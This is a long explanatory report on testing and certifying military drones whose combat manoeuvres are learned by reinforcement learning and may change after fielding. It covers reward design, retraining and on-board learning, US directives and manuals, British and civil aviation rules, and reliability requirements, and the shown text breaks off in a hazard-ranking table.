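# Testing and certifying military drones whose combat manoeuvres are learned and can change after fielding

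## What a learned combat manoeuvre is and how it can change after fielding

The software that flies combat drones, which are military aircraft with no crew on board, has traditionally followed rules that engineers wrote by hand, such as holding a set height, turning at a set rate and keeping the load on the wings below a limit. In recent years companies and research agencies have also built software that learns how to turn, chase or dodge through long practice in a simulator. Engineers choose the goal and the practice conditions, and the training produces the manoeuvre. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), from the US military research agency DARPA, describes flights in December 2022 in which software of this kind controlled a full-size fighter, a modified F-16 known as the X-62A, with a safety pilot on board.

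A learned controller is software that turns sensor readings into flight commands, and its behaviour comes from training instead of hand-written rules. Before fielding one, an armed force has to show that it works through verification, which checks that the system meets its specification, and validation, which checks that the specification meets the real need. Military users then run an operational test in realistic conditions, separate from the developer's own tests. Each result applies only to the version tested and only within stated operating conditions, meaning the range of weather, speeds, opponents, sensor states and missions that the claim covers. If the behaviour changes after fielding, some results no longer apply to the aircraft in service, and someone has to work out which ones.

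### What the controller senses and commands

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) gives the most detailed public description of a learned dogfighter, which Lockheed Martin engineers entered in a 2020 tournament of simulated F-16s. The controller received its own aircraft's position, speed, acceleration, attitude, fuel and thrust, and the opponent's position, speed and attitude. The simulator supplied all of this without sensor noise. That made the task easier than real flight, where an aircraft has to estimate where its opponent is. Fifty times a second, the controller put out four numbers, for the ailerons (which roll the aircraft), the elevator (which raises or lowers the nose), the rudder and the throttle. It computed them with a neural network, a large web of multiplications and additions. Training sets the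 multipliers, which are the controller's trained numbers.

In other designs, the learned part gives commands to an ordinary autopilot, which flies the aircraft. In *DRG-MAPPO* (2026), a simulation study of cooperative air combat, it picks from a list of 12 commands such as "turn left by 30°", which the paper calls a tactical-level action space. A tester can read the list and check how the autopilot carries out each command, whereas a learned system that sets four continuous controls 50 times a second can produce any motion that the airframe permits.

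### How scoring and practice shape the manoeuvre

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A simulator scores the outcome of the software's actions, and an algorithm adjusts the trained numbers to make higher scores more likely. An untrained controller almost never points the aircraft's nose at an opponent, so wins and losses are too rare to learn from at first. Developers therefore build the score from smaller terms. *BVR Sim* (2026), an open air-combat simulator, still uses this method. It adds up weighted terms for missile evasion, safe altitude and survival, among others, and setting a weight to zero switches that term off.

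Two terms from Pope and colleagues make a small worked example. Suppose the opponent is 2,000 feet ahead and flying away, with the controller's nose exactly on it. For one of their trained controllers this firing position earns 3 points at every step. A second term penalises low flight, where $h$ is the height in feet:

$$r_{\text{low}} = -4\left[1 - \frac{1}{1+e^{-(h-1300)/20}}\right]$$

At 5,000 feet the penalty is almost zero and the total is +3. At 1,300 feet the penalty is 2 and the total falls to +1. The two terms cancel at about 1,278 feet. At 1,200 feet the penalty is 3.97 and the total is −0.97, so the shot is no longer worth having. Training adds up these scores over many steps, so the controller also learns to set up a good position in advance.

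The formula penalises low flying but does not forbid it. In that simulator, an aircraft that sank below 1,000 feet lost the match. The team's second version sank below that height in 7 of 300 evaluation matches, even though its score included the penalty, while the version that went to the tournament did so in none.

Training does not teach a controller to respect limits that the score and the simulator leave out. The simulations in which the X-62A's controllers first beat human pilots had no rules on how "not to break the airplane", according to the DARPA programme manager in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*; the team added structural limits before live flight. Designers also choose what counts as a "good firing position". Pope and colleagues' simulator used a 2° cone reaching from 500 to 3,000 feet. *Coordinated Strategies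 in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses 8° and 3.5 km, nearly four times the range, so a controller trained with that zone is rewarded for different flying.

A score can also measure closeness to a path drawn in advance. In *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026) used this method to train a controller to fly loops and rolls for a pilot-training simulator, mostly from a starting height of 4,000 feet. From other heights the barrel roll was distorted, because the controller's training had included little variation in altitude. Those heights were outside its operating conditions, and the software gives no warning when this happens.

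*Learning-Based Multi-Stage Strategy for a Fixed-Wing Aircraft to Evade a Missile* (2025) trained a simulated aircraft to make a defensive turn, one stage of its evasion strategy, by rewarding it for holding a large roll. Training settled after 3,000 practice runs. The study then tested the turn for 25 seconds with a missile 21 km behind, flying at 800 metres a second. The missile covers 20 km in that time, which is less than its starting distance from the aircraft, so the test shows that the controller can fly a circle but gives very little evidence about whether the circle saves the aircraft.

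Pope and colleagues first trained their controller against easy opponents that followed scripts. Once it won more than half its matches, they added harder ones, including earlier copies of itself and imitations of rival teams' entries, and the training program selected the difficult opponents more often. Parts of the controller took up to a month to train. The trained controller beat an experienced F-16 pilot five matches to none, but the matches were simulated and it had perfect knowledge of where he was. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, an account by a company whose software has flown the X-62A, describes a similar league of opponents that runs millions of simulated dogfights a day. Earlier copies make useful opponents because they stay close to the controller's own level, but they also share its habits, so even a very large league can lack an opponent that fights like a particular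 enemy.

A learned manoeuvre may look unlike anything in a pilot's handbook. In autumn 2025, students of the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew learned missile evasion on the X-62A in a project called Have Remy. James Wang, a flight test engineer on the project, told Aerospace America that one controller went into a left turn by banking right and pushing the nose away, instead of banking left and pulling, so that the crew floated in their seats. Nobody could have predicted that from the design. Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, contrast this problem with building a bridge, where engineers can calculate the load before construction starts. They argue that no such engineering science exists for autonomous systems on any but the simplest missions, and that knowing the algorithm and the training data does not tell anyone how well the product will perform.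 Changing a learned manoeuvre is so expensive because confidence in it comes from trying it out.

### Manoeuvre and engagement

A manoeuvre changes an aircraft's position and the direction it points, while an engagement runs from choosing a target to using a weapon against it. Under the US definition, an autonomous weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that this definition depends on the operator's role, not on technical sophistication. Learning to manoeuvre therefore does not by itself make a drone an autonomous weapon, since a person may still choose every target. A weapon that contains only hand-written rules can be autonomous if those rules pick the target.

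Developers can combine manoeuvring and weapon release in one learned system or keep them separate. In *DRG-MAPPO*, a single trained network does both, with 11 commands that move the aircraft and one that launches a missile. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) describes a narrower task, in which a learned controller used live infrared sensor data to fly the X-62A into an intercept position against a real jet 27 times in eight flights. The company mentions no weapon release.

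Training can blur the line between manoeuvring and deciding to fire. The 2020 tournament had no trigger, and the opponent lost health whenever it was inside the cone. A controller trained this way flies as if every alignment were a shot. If a designer later sets a real gun to fire on the same alignment, the manoeuvre becomes the decision to fire. This risk is lower for a turn that was scored on surviving a missile.

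### The example drone

The running example is a fictional uncrewed jet from a fleet of 100. Hand-written software handles take-off, navigation and landing. When the sensors indicate an approaching missile, a learned controller takes over the flight controls and flies a defensive turn. A person chooses the targets and authorises any weapon.

A safety layer, which is separate, fixed software, sits between the learned controller and the control surfaces. It monitors the controller and overrides it when the drone nears a limit, such as a minimum height. It then flies a simple backup manoeuvre that engineers have already verified, such as levelling the wings and climbing. Engineers call this technique run-time assurance.

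Every eight weeks the developer trains a new controller on the ground, partly on flight records from the fleet, and the operator loads it onto all 100 aircraft. Between releases, nothing on board changes the controller's trained parameters.

### Four cases of change

"The software adapts" can mean several things, and they differ in how much of the test record they leave standing.

| Case | What changes | Who sees the change before it is used | Which earlier test evidence it puts in doubt |
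|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen controller | Nothing in the controller; its trained numbers no longer change after release | There is no change to see | None, as long as the hardware and the operating conditions stay as tested |
| In-mission adaptation | Behaviour, in response to recent experience in the same flight; the trained numbers stay fixed | Nobody sees the particular change, though testers can study the mechanism beforehand | Tests that began with no flight history, or that were too short for one to build up |
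| Retrained version | The trained numbers, changed on the ground and then loaded onto the fleet | Developer, testers and approving authority, if they have time to look | Every simulation and flight result that depended on the old manoeuvre |
| On-board learning | The trained numbers of a single drone, while it is in service | Nobody, unless the drone holds the change back for review | The same results, and also the assumption that one tested drone stands for the other 99 |

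A frozen controller is the easiest case, but its behaviour can still change with the hardware it runs on. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks with identical inputs on different models of graphics processor and got outputs that differed by around a millionth. These differences compounded 50 times a second and sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team suspected that the processors rounded numbers differently, and retrained the controllers with inputs cut to six decimal places and commands cut to two. A new flight computer in the example drone could therefore invalidate earlier test results, even if nobody had changed the controller.

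In-mission adaptation requires some memory. Two of the 13 versions in the same study took in a record of past states, while the others reacted only to the current state. In all 13, a selector chose ten times a second which of two or three frozen sub-controllers should fly, and it used them in different proportions against an opponent that moved at random than against a copy of the controller. Without memory, this switching is not strictly adaptation, although an observer on the ground would see a drone that changes its style to suit its enemy. Testers can assess a memoryless controller by sampling situations, because it has one way of responding to each. If the controller has memory, they must also sample histories, which are far more numerous.

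A retrained version needs a regression test, which repeats earlier tests to find what the change has made worse. An overall score is not enough for this, as two late versions of the tournament controller show. They differed by one extra day of training. Over 300 matches, the surplus of wins over losses rose from 119 to 126, but losses from sinking through the height floor rose from none to three. Chance could easily explain an increase that small, but a developer who looked only at the surplus would have missed it. Strength tests of the airframe remain valid after retraining. So do most tests of the safety layer, unless the new turn reaches the limits faster or from an unfamiliar attitude.

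On-board learning multiplies the number of versions of a manoeuvre. If each of the 100 example drones flew twice a week and updated itself after every flight, the fleet would go through about 10,400 versions in a year, and any two aircraft might fly the same turn differently.

### What public sources confirm

Public sources confirm that learned controllers have flown in tests, but none considered here shows one flying combat manoeuvres in operational service. Besides the X-62A, the test aircraft include an AI-flown F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, reported by DARPA (2026). Saab has also let a simulation-trained controller fly its Gripen E fighter in beyond-visual-range trials, according to Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*. These controllers were probably frozen. The accounts describe training on the ground followed by flight,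 and in Have Remy the crew picked a finished controller from a tablet, but none explicitly states that the trained numbers stayed fixed in the air.

There is better evidence for retraining between test flights. Pilots on the X-62A complained that Shield AI's controller closed in too aggressively for a gun shot, so engineers added a limit on closing speed to its training. The company says the controller improved immediately but gives no figures. Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) says that engineers developed and tested updates within hours and sent them to the aircraft, but it doesn't say whether an update meant new training or corrected code. The Aviationist (2026) found it unclear whether those flights were part of a repeated cycle of training and flying. Fast updating is still only a hope for the operational fleet. Shield AI expects that the Air Force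 will eventually fly, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which cites Defense News.

These sources contain no information about in-mission adaptation or on-board learning, either in testing or in service. Company texts use the word "adapt" freely but describe no mechanism. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that crews sometimes loaded new controllers after take-off, but this replaced one finished version with another. The lack of information is weak evidence either way, since the same programme withheld even the results of its first dogfights as classified.

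Not every autonomous aircraft uses learned manoeuvres. Autopilots and terrain-avoidance systems act on their own, and Pope and colleagues described those in use in 2021 as rule-based. In October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad orders to a YFQ-44A, one of the US Air Force's planned Collaborative Combat Aircraft, and the drone's software worked out the manoeuvres. According to Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, the Air Force gave no details of that software, so the flight cannot count as evidence for any of the four cases.

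## Finding out what the existing rules demand and what they leave out

The Pentagon documents that come closest to covering learned combat manoeuvres are Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons, and Manual 5000.101, on testing artificial intelligence (AI). The directive applies to a weapon regardless of how its software was produced, and its strictest requirements depend on who selects the target. The manual has more detailed procedures for trained software but excludes reinforcement learning, the usual way of learning manoeuvres. A programme manager therefore has a general duty to test a learned manoeuvre, and to test it again after changes, but neither document contains a procedure for doing so.

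### Which aircraft Directive 3000.09 covers

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) replaced a 2012 version and applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, individually or as a specific group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft. As Lawfare explains, the directive only sets out which weapons need an extra level of review, although many people inside and outside the Pentagon believe that it bans some.

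The example drone counts as semi-autonomous because a person chooses its targets. Paragraph 1.1.b excludes unarmed platforms, so the directive would not cover the same drone without weapons. The unarmed drone would still make the same learned turn, with the same risk of flying into a friendly jet.

Section 3 of the directive sets the testing requirements for every covered weapon, however the programme buys it. Both the developer's tests and the operational test have to be realistic, with an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. For the example drone, someone has to play an enemy who has watched the turn and changes the timing or angle of the next missile shot, so a fixed set of shots would not be enough. The testers must also look for unanticipated behaviour, run repeated cyber tests, and confirm that the software "can be rapidly reprogrammed on new input data", which in effect requires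 a programme to show that it can retrain quickly.

The directive sets no pass mark for reliability. It requires programmes to minimise failures, which its glossary defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. An unintended engagement is the use of force against someone or something that commanders did not mean to attack. When an evasive turn fails, usually only the drone is lost, so the definition is little help in deciding how often the turn has to work. The directive also puts the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of work on minimum reliability thresholds.

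### Senior review and its exemptions

An autonomous weapon needs two further approvals, one before formal development and one before fielding, unless it belongs to an exempt group. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve it before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve it before fielding.

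At the development stage, these officials check that the design leaves room for human judgement over the use of force and can keep an engagement within the intended time and area, and that the programme has a test plan. At the fielding stage, they need test results from realistic conditions. They must also verify that the programme monitors changes in the environment, the input data and how units use the weapon, and that it can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. A legal review accompanies both decisions.

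Directive 3000.09 exempts four groups from the senior review, though not from testing:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base or a crewed vehicle against sudden or massed attack, and that target objects, not people;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles, again by targeting objects;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force against objects, as a jammer does.

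The example drone belongs to the first group. Its programme has to document that judgement before development and again before fielding, but no senior official reviews the learned turn. If an upgrade let the drone fire small interceptors at incoming missiles without waiting for a command, while an operator watched and could stop it, the drone would have an autonomous mode. It would probably still be exempt from senior review, because it would be shooting at missiles to defend an uncrewed aircraft. If the same mode could also pick out and attack enemy fighters, the drone would need the review.

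The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the testing duties in section 3. Outsiders can rarely see how the reviews work in practice. A Pentagon spokesperson said the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

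### Testing again after a change

Once a weapon has completed its first operational test, Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate" verification and testing of any further change to make sure critical safety features still work. Programmes should use automated tools such as simulation wherever feasible. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs this work.

How much testing a change needs depends on whether it affects the system's operating states or its state transition matrix. An operating state is a value or set of values that reflects the status of the system, and each new or revised state needs its own tests. The state transition matrix records which states can follow which, and a change to it may require a new operational test of the whole system.

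A small example shows how much depends on the way a programme defines its states. Let the example drone have three: cruise, learned turn and backup manoeuvre, in that order. The rows give the current state and the columns the next one, and a 1 means that the software allows the step:

$$T=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0\\1&1&1\\1&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

After a backup manoeuvre, this drone must return to cruise before it can start another learned turn. If a new release lets it go straight back into the turn, the 0 in the bottom row becomes a 1, and the drone may need a whole-system test. Even if retraining replaces every trained number in the controller, the matrix stays the same. The programme could then argue that the turn is a revised state that needs only tailored tests, or even that no state has changed. If the states were defined more finely, by height, speed and bank angle, almost any retraining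 would change the matrix. The directive does not specify how detailed the states must be, so developers and testers should agree on this before the first release.

A weapon that went through senior review also needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" enough to put it outside what the officials approved. The comparison is with the approved weapon, not the latest release, so a series of small changes can together require a new review.

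The directive does not define "algorithm", so it is unclear whether retraining changes one. The glossary of Manual 5000.101 defines an algorithm as a mathematical process that creates an AI model when run on data. By that definition, retraining produces a new model and does not change the algorithm. However, the directive's section on testing refers to reprogramming "autonomy algorithms" on new data, which suggests that data can change an algorithm. A programme can ask the directive's working group whether a weapon needs senior approval, and would be wise to settle the limits on retraining at the first review.

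The directive has no specific rule for on-board learning. Read literally, its requirement to test any further change covers changes a drone makes to itself, so each of the roughly 10,400 versions a year in the example fleet would need some testing. The director might accept tests of the updating process instead, but the directive doesn't describe any. In-mission adaptation doesn't change the released software, so the tests before fielding have to cover that adaptation.

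### What Manual 5000.101 adds

The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which took effect on 9 December 2024, sets out operational test procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The Pentagon may have revised it since, so a programme should check the Directives Division's current edition before relying on a paragraph number.

The manual requires testers to keep a set of data that developers never see. Otherwise, a developer can fit a system to the test, even by accident. Developers use training data to set the model's parameters and validation data to tune the training process. They share a third set, the test data, with the testers. The fourth set, the independent test data, may not contain any example from the other three. It must resemble real operations and include familiar cases, unfamiliar cases and some faulty inputs. The operational test agency holds this set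 in reserve and should enlarge it over time.

Test plans under the manual must record when, how and how often developers train a model, including any training during a test event. They must also track versions of the model and its data, and identify the regression tests that each round of training requires. If someone retrained a controller between the third and fourth test flights, the record would show that the two flights tested different controllers. According to the manual, training twice on the same inputs can produce two different models. The programme therefore has to keep each version's trained parameters, because the training recipe alone is not enough to recover an old version. Testers are expected to help write the contracts that give them access to those parameters.

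For the period after fielding, the programme manager must set the criteria that trigger new operational tests, and the test strategy must include a plan for monitoring changes in the design or the environment. The manual leaves the criteria to each programme. For the example drone, they might include a new sensor, a new enemy missile, or a fall in the share of turns that defeat a missile. Test organisations must also enable timely detection of data drift, which occurs when the inputs in service come to differ from those in training. They must also support monitoring and control of the fielded system, for instance by making it possible "to revert to prior versions or safer modes". In the example fleet, the operator would keep the previous controller ready to load on all 100 aircraft.

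### What the exclusion of reinforcement learning means

Paragraph 1.1.b of Manual 5000.101 excludes reinforcement learning, generative AI and other advanced types of AI until test procedures for them mature. The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train software on examples with known correct answers.

The difference shows up in the measurements. Suppose the example drone's missile-warning software learned from labelled sensor recordings. Testers replay 100 recordings that contain a missile, along with many that don't. The software recognises 95 of the missiles and raises 9 false alarms. Its recall, the share of missiles it found, is 95%. Its precision, the share of its warnings that were right, is 95 out of 104, or about 91%.

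Testers have no such set of correct answers for the learned turn, because several different turns may defeat the same missile and each command changes the situation in which the controller chooses the next one. A stored recording doesn't change in response to those commands, so testers have to judge whole encounters, in a simulator or in the air.

The exclusion therefore means that the manual covers an aircraft's missile-warning software but not the turn that the software triggers. It also makes the training method matter more than the risk. The manual would apply to a controller trained to copy recorded turns by human pilots, because that is supervised learning, but not to one that learned almost the same turn by trial and error, even though it would be just as dangerous to other aircraft.

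The turn still has to be tested, because Directive 3000.09 and the Pentagon's general instructions on operational tests apply to an armed drone. But the programme has no official test method, so it has to write one and persuade the testers to accept it. As a result, two programmes with similar controllers may end up with different standards.

Much of the manual would still work for a learned manoeuvre. Training records, monitoring, triggers for new tests and a stored earlier version are useful for any trained controller. To adapt the use of withheld data, testers could hold back missile types, starting positions and enemy tactics instead of recordings. The programme should write these measures into the contract, because a contractor under time pressure could otherwise cite paragraph 1.1.b to decline them.

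### Who is left to apply the rules

The operational test office has lost about half its staff. In a memorandum of 28 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 people to 46 (30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader). He cited an internal review that found redundant functions, and expected to save more than $300 million a year. The armed services' own test agencies carry out most operational tests, so the cut did not remove most of the testers. But the central office directs the retesting of changed weapons, sets standards for collecting data after fielding, and wrote the manual that still needs a method for reinforcement learning. With half the staff, it will probably do that work more slowly or leave more of it to the programmes.

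Monitoring may also be weak. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials, each from a different Pentagon AI project. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to WSKG's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps to teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts. The survey covered only ten of more than 300 projects, so it cannot show how common the problem is, and some of the ten were at an early stage. But without monitoring, a programme cannot tell when its drones are operating outside the conditions in which it tested them.

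### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered yearly reviews. This is the directive's first fixed revision cycle, according to *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS. As of 2 December 2026, no reliable public report had shown that the Pentagon had issued the update. Any effect on testing is therefore unknown, and the 2023 text remains the best available guide.

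Public proposals for the update have concentrated on definitions. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, calls for updating the definitions rather than overhauling them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as itself a weapon system. Definitions affect testing indirectly, because they determine which weapons are exempt from senior review. Under a definition as broad as CSIS's, the example drone's programme might have to justify its exemption again.

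NSPM-11 also requires national security agencies to ensure that their AI is reliable and robust. It defines robustness as holding a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This standard is hard to meet for a learned manoeuvre, because test results support a claim only within the operating conditions. Agencies must also ensure that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval, so the developer of the example drone could not load a retrained version every eight weeks on its own authority.

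The memorandum also called for standardised methods of testing and verification within 120 days, by 3 October. Intelligence and defence officials were to submit the methods to the White House, at whatever level of classification they needed, for review before any publication. The methods may therefore exist but not be public. Agencies must then update their other guidance to match, which could lead to a new edition of Manual 5000.101.

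### The argument over speed

The administration argues that slow approval is dangerous too. In NSPM-11, it blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that held back adoption while competitors fielded their own systems. The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reports that in September 2026 Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command and argued that war is changing faster than the process that supports it. The article also gives an estimate that drones cause about 70% of Russian casualties in Ukraine, which is evidence for the importance of cheap drones more than for learned manoeuvres on jets. Learned controllers add another reason for speed. An enemy who finds a weakness in the example drone's turn can exploit it until a retrained version arrives, and each week spent on approval extends that period.

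MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* reports that the team setting up the new command wants competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems it expands. Combat provides a realistic enemy, but it is a late stage to discover a fault. Because no two engagements are alike, it is also hard to tell from combat results whether a new version is better than the old one. The team's letter of 19 October gave no date for the start of operational testing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command itself is due to reach its first level of readiness by 1 October 2027.

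A Senate proposal would give a similar command its own authority over operational tests, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. This could shorten the wait for a test, but the organisation that wants to field a drone would also judge whether it was ready.

A Pentagon memorandum on counter-drone systems shows what a faster rule on retesting could look like. It requires approving officials to reuse earlier test data and to treat delay as an operational risk. The services may not repeat a weapons safety review for the same system, configuration and use "unless a material change creates a new risk", according to a release published in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. The rule does not apply to combat drones in general. It would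 be difficult to apply to a learned controller, because nobody knows whether retraining has created a new risk until someone has tested the new version.

Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, raised the most detailed objection in Congress in a letter to Hegseth a week after the memorandum. He warned that a rushed update could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and that allies might respond by closing their bases or airspace to US forces. An enemy who understood this could manipulate a hastily fielded weapon to cause such an incident. Gallego asked how the Pentagon would prevent friendly fire and manipulation, and how it would reduce the risk from any revision that compressed testing. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) adds that the memorandum reversed several oversight requirements from the Biden administration.

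Gallego had received no answer when he spoke to the news outlet NOTUS the following week. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that Directive 3000.09 has always kept a human operator in the loop. However, the 2023 text requires appropriate human judgement over the use of force, not an operator in the loop, and it allows autonomous weapons. The official's answer also leaves out testing, which is still needed because an operator who approves a target has no influence on whether a learned manoeuvre works.

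Others are less worried. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of the directive at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, pointed out that any policy on AI may be out of date within six months. Gallego's concerns and the case for speed are partly compatible, because an official can sign a form in two days instead of two months without any loss of evidence, though flying fewer test encounters does reduce the evidence.

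The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the Pentagon could no longer rewrite them without Congress. It would also require the Pentagon to report incidents with autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety tests with Congress. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the bill's path as uncertain, and the House version as less specific and more deferential to the Pentagon.

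### British and civil aviation rules

The UK Ministry of Defence published its policy JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, in November 2024. It sets duties for AI projects across British defence throughout their life. Its general wording is not limited to one training method, so it covers a controller trained by reinforcement learning and one that keeps learning in service. But JSP 936 deals with responsibility and risk and does not provide a test procedure, so a British programme would still have to work out for itself how to test a learned manoeuvre.

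Civil aviation guidance is more technical and narrower. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which does not regulate military aircraft, issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024. The paper covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, in which software looks for patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves reinforcement learning for later. Developers must finish training before approval, so the paper does not cover learning in service.

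The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked together on ARP6983/ED-324, a process for developing aviation products that contain machine learning. They planned its first edition around supervised learning, with a model that stays fixed after release. EASA and the standards bodies stopped at about the same point as the Pentagon's testers, although they work on different aircraft. This suggests that reinforcement learning is missing because nobody has an accepted method for it, rather than because one office overlooked it.

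The table shows how each document applies to an armed drone whose manoeuvre came from reinforcement learning.

| Document | Frozen controller | In-mission adaptation | Retrained version | On-board learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Realistic testing before fielding | Same testing; no specific method | Appropriate retesting; a new senior review if a reviewed weapon differs substantially | Retesting duty on a literal reading; no method |
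| Manual 5000.101 | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope, though its records, triggers and stored versions are useful | Outside its scope |
| NSPM-11 | General duty to test; methods not public | Same general duty | Government approval for material changes by a company | General duty of control; no specific rule |
| JSP 936 | General duties; no test procedure | General duties; no test procedure | General duties; no test procedure | General duties; no test procedure |
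| EASA concept paper | Outside its scope; a supervised controller could qualify | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope for any training method |
| ARP6983/ED-324, planned first edition | Outside its scope; a supervised controller could qualify | Outside its scope | Outside its scope | Outside its scope for any training method |

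## Writing a reliability requirement and working out how many trials it needs

Directive 3000.09 sets no pass mark, so a programme has to write its own reliability requirement, and the failure rate it chooses determines how many trials it needs. Testers need about 300 trials without a failure to show that a manoeuvre fails less than once in 100 tries, and about three million to show that it fails less than once in a million. No programme could fly that many trials, so it has to decide early which failures must be that rare and what evidence besides flight tests could support the claim.

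### Four claims inside the word "reliable"

*Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) points out that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions. A useful reliability claim therefore has to state what it covers. For a combat drone, "reliable" combines at least four claims: it does not crash or collide (flight safety), it stays inside its assigned area and time (containment), it attacks only what an operator sent it to attack (targeting), and it wins often enough to be worth using (effectiveness).

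For the containment claim, U.S. Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires a weapon to end an engagement or ask the operator for input if it cannot keep the engagement within the intended area and time. For the targeting claim, a drone that avoids mistakes by never engaging would not comply with the directive.

Each claim needs operating conditions. For the example drone, they might read as follows. The drone flies between 5,000 and 30,000 feet at 300 to 500 knots, with a working missile-warning sensor. One missile of a listed type approaches from any direction, fired from 10 to 40 km away. Friendly aircraft may be as close as 2 km when the turn begins. Within those conditions, the four requirements could be:

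- Flight safety: fewer than 1 in 1,000 defensive turns end with the drone hitting the ground, hitting a friendly aircraft or breaking up in the air.
- Containment: with or without a radio link, the drone leaves its assigned airspace, or continues an attack past its time limit, on fewer than 1 in 1,000 flights.
- Targeting: fewer than 1 in 10,000 weapon releases hit anything except the target that the operator selected, including releases that follow a defensive turn.
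- Effectiveness: against an opponent who has watched earlier turns, the drone survives the missile and resumes its mission in at least 80% of encounters.

The numbers are illustrative, and commanders would have to set the real ones. The wording matters as much as the numbers, because without "resumes its mission", a drone that flew home at every warning could pass the effectiveness test.

Each claim needs different evidence. Containment depends mostly on hand-written navigation software, which testers can check by cutting the radio link and feeding in false positions. Targeting depends on the sensors and the weapon, but also on the learned turn, because a hard turn can swing a sensor off its target and the software may then pick up a different object. To test effectiveness, testers need good models of enemy missiles, which they hardly need for flight safety.

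Flight safety, containment and targeting requirements are also harder to verify because they concern what the drone must not do. Tate and Sparrow contrast this with a marksman, who can prove that he can hit a six-inch target at 400 metres by hitting it. Nobody tries to prove that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. Armies rely on screening and training instead, but a drone's designers have to build the restraint into the machine and then produce convincing evidence of it.

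### How MIL-STD-882E ranks a hazard

Directive 3000.09 refers programmes to the Pentagon's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (2012). The current edition is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). Hales (2023) explains in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status* that the change added civilian harm to the definitions and requirements, but she lists no changes to the ranking tables. A Pentagon working group has since found 62 gaps in the standard. In *MIL-STD-882E*, DeLuca and Vega (2024) describe an edition F as a plan that still needed approval. The Department of the Air Force's *DAFI91-202_AFMCSUP_AEDCSUP* (2026), a local safety supplement dated 1 May, still cites edition E.

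The standard ranks each hazard by the worst harm it could do. A death or a loss of $10 million or more is Catastrophic. A loss of $1 million to $10 million is Critical, $100,000 to $1 million is Marginal, and anything less is Negligible. Injuries are graded on the same scale. The programme then estimates how likely the mishap is and finds the risk level in a matrix of severity and likelihood. The probabilities below are the standard's own examples, which a programme may replace if it documents its choice.

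| Probability of the mishap | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
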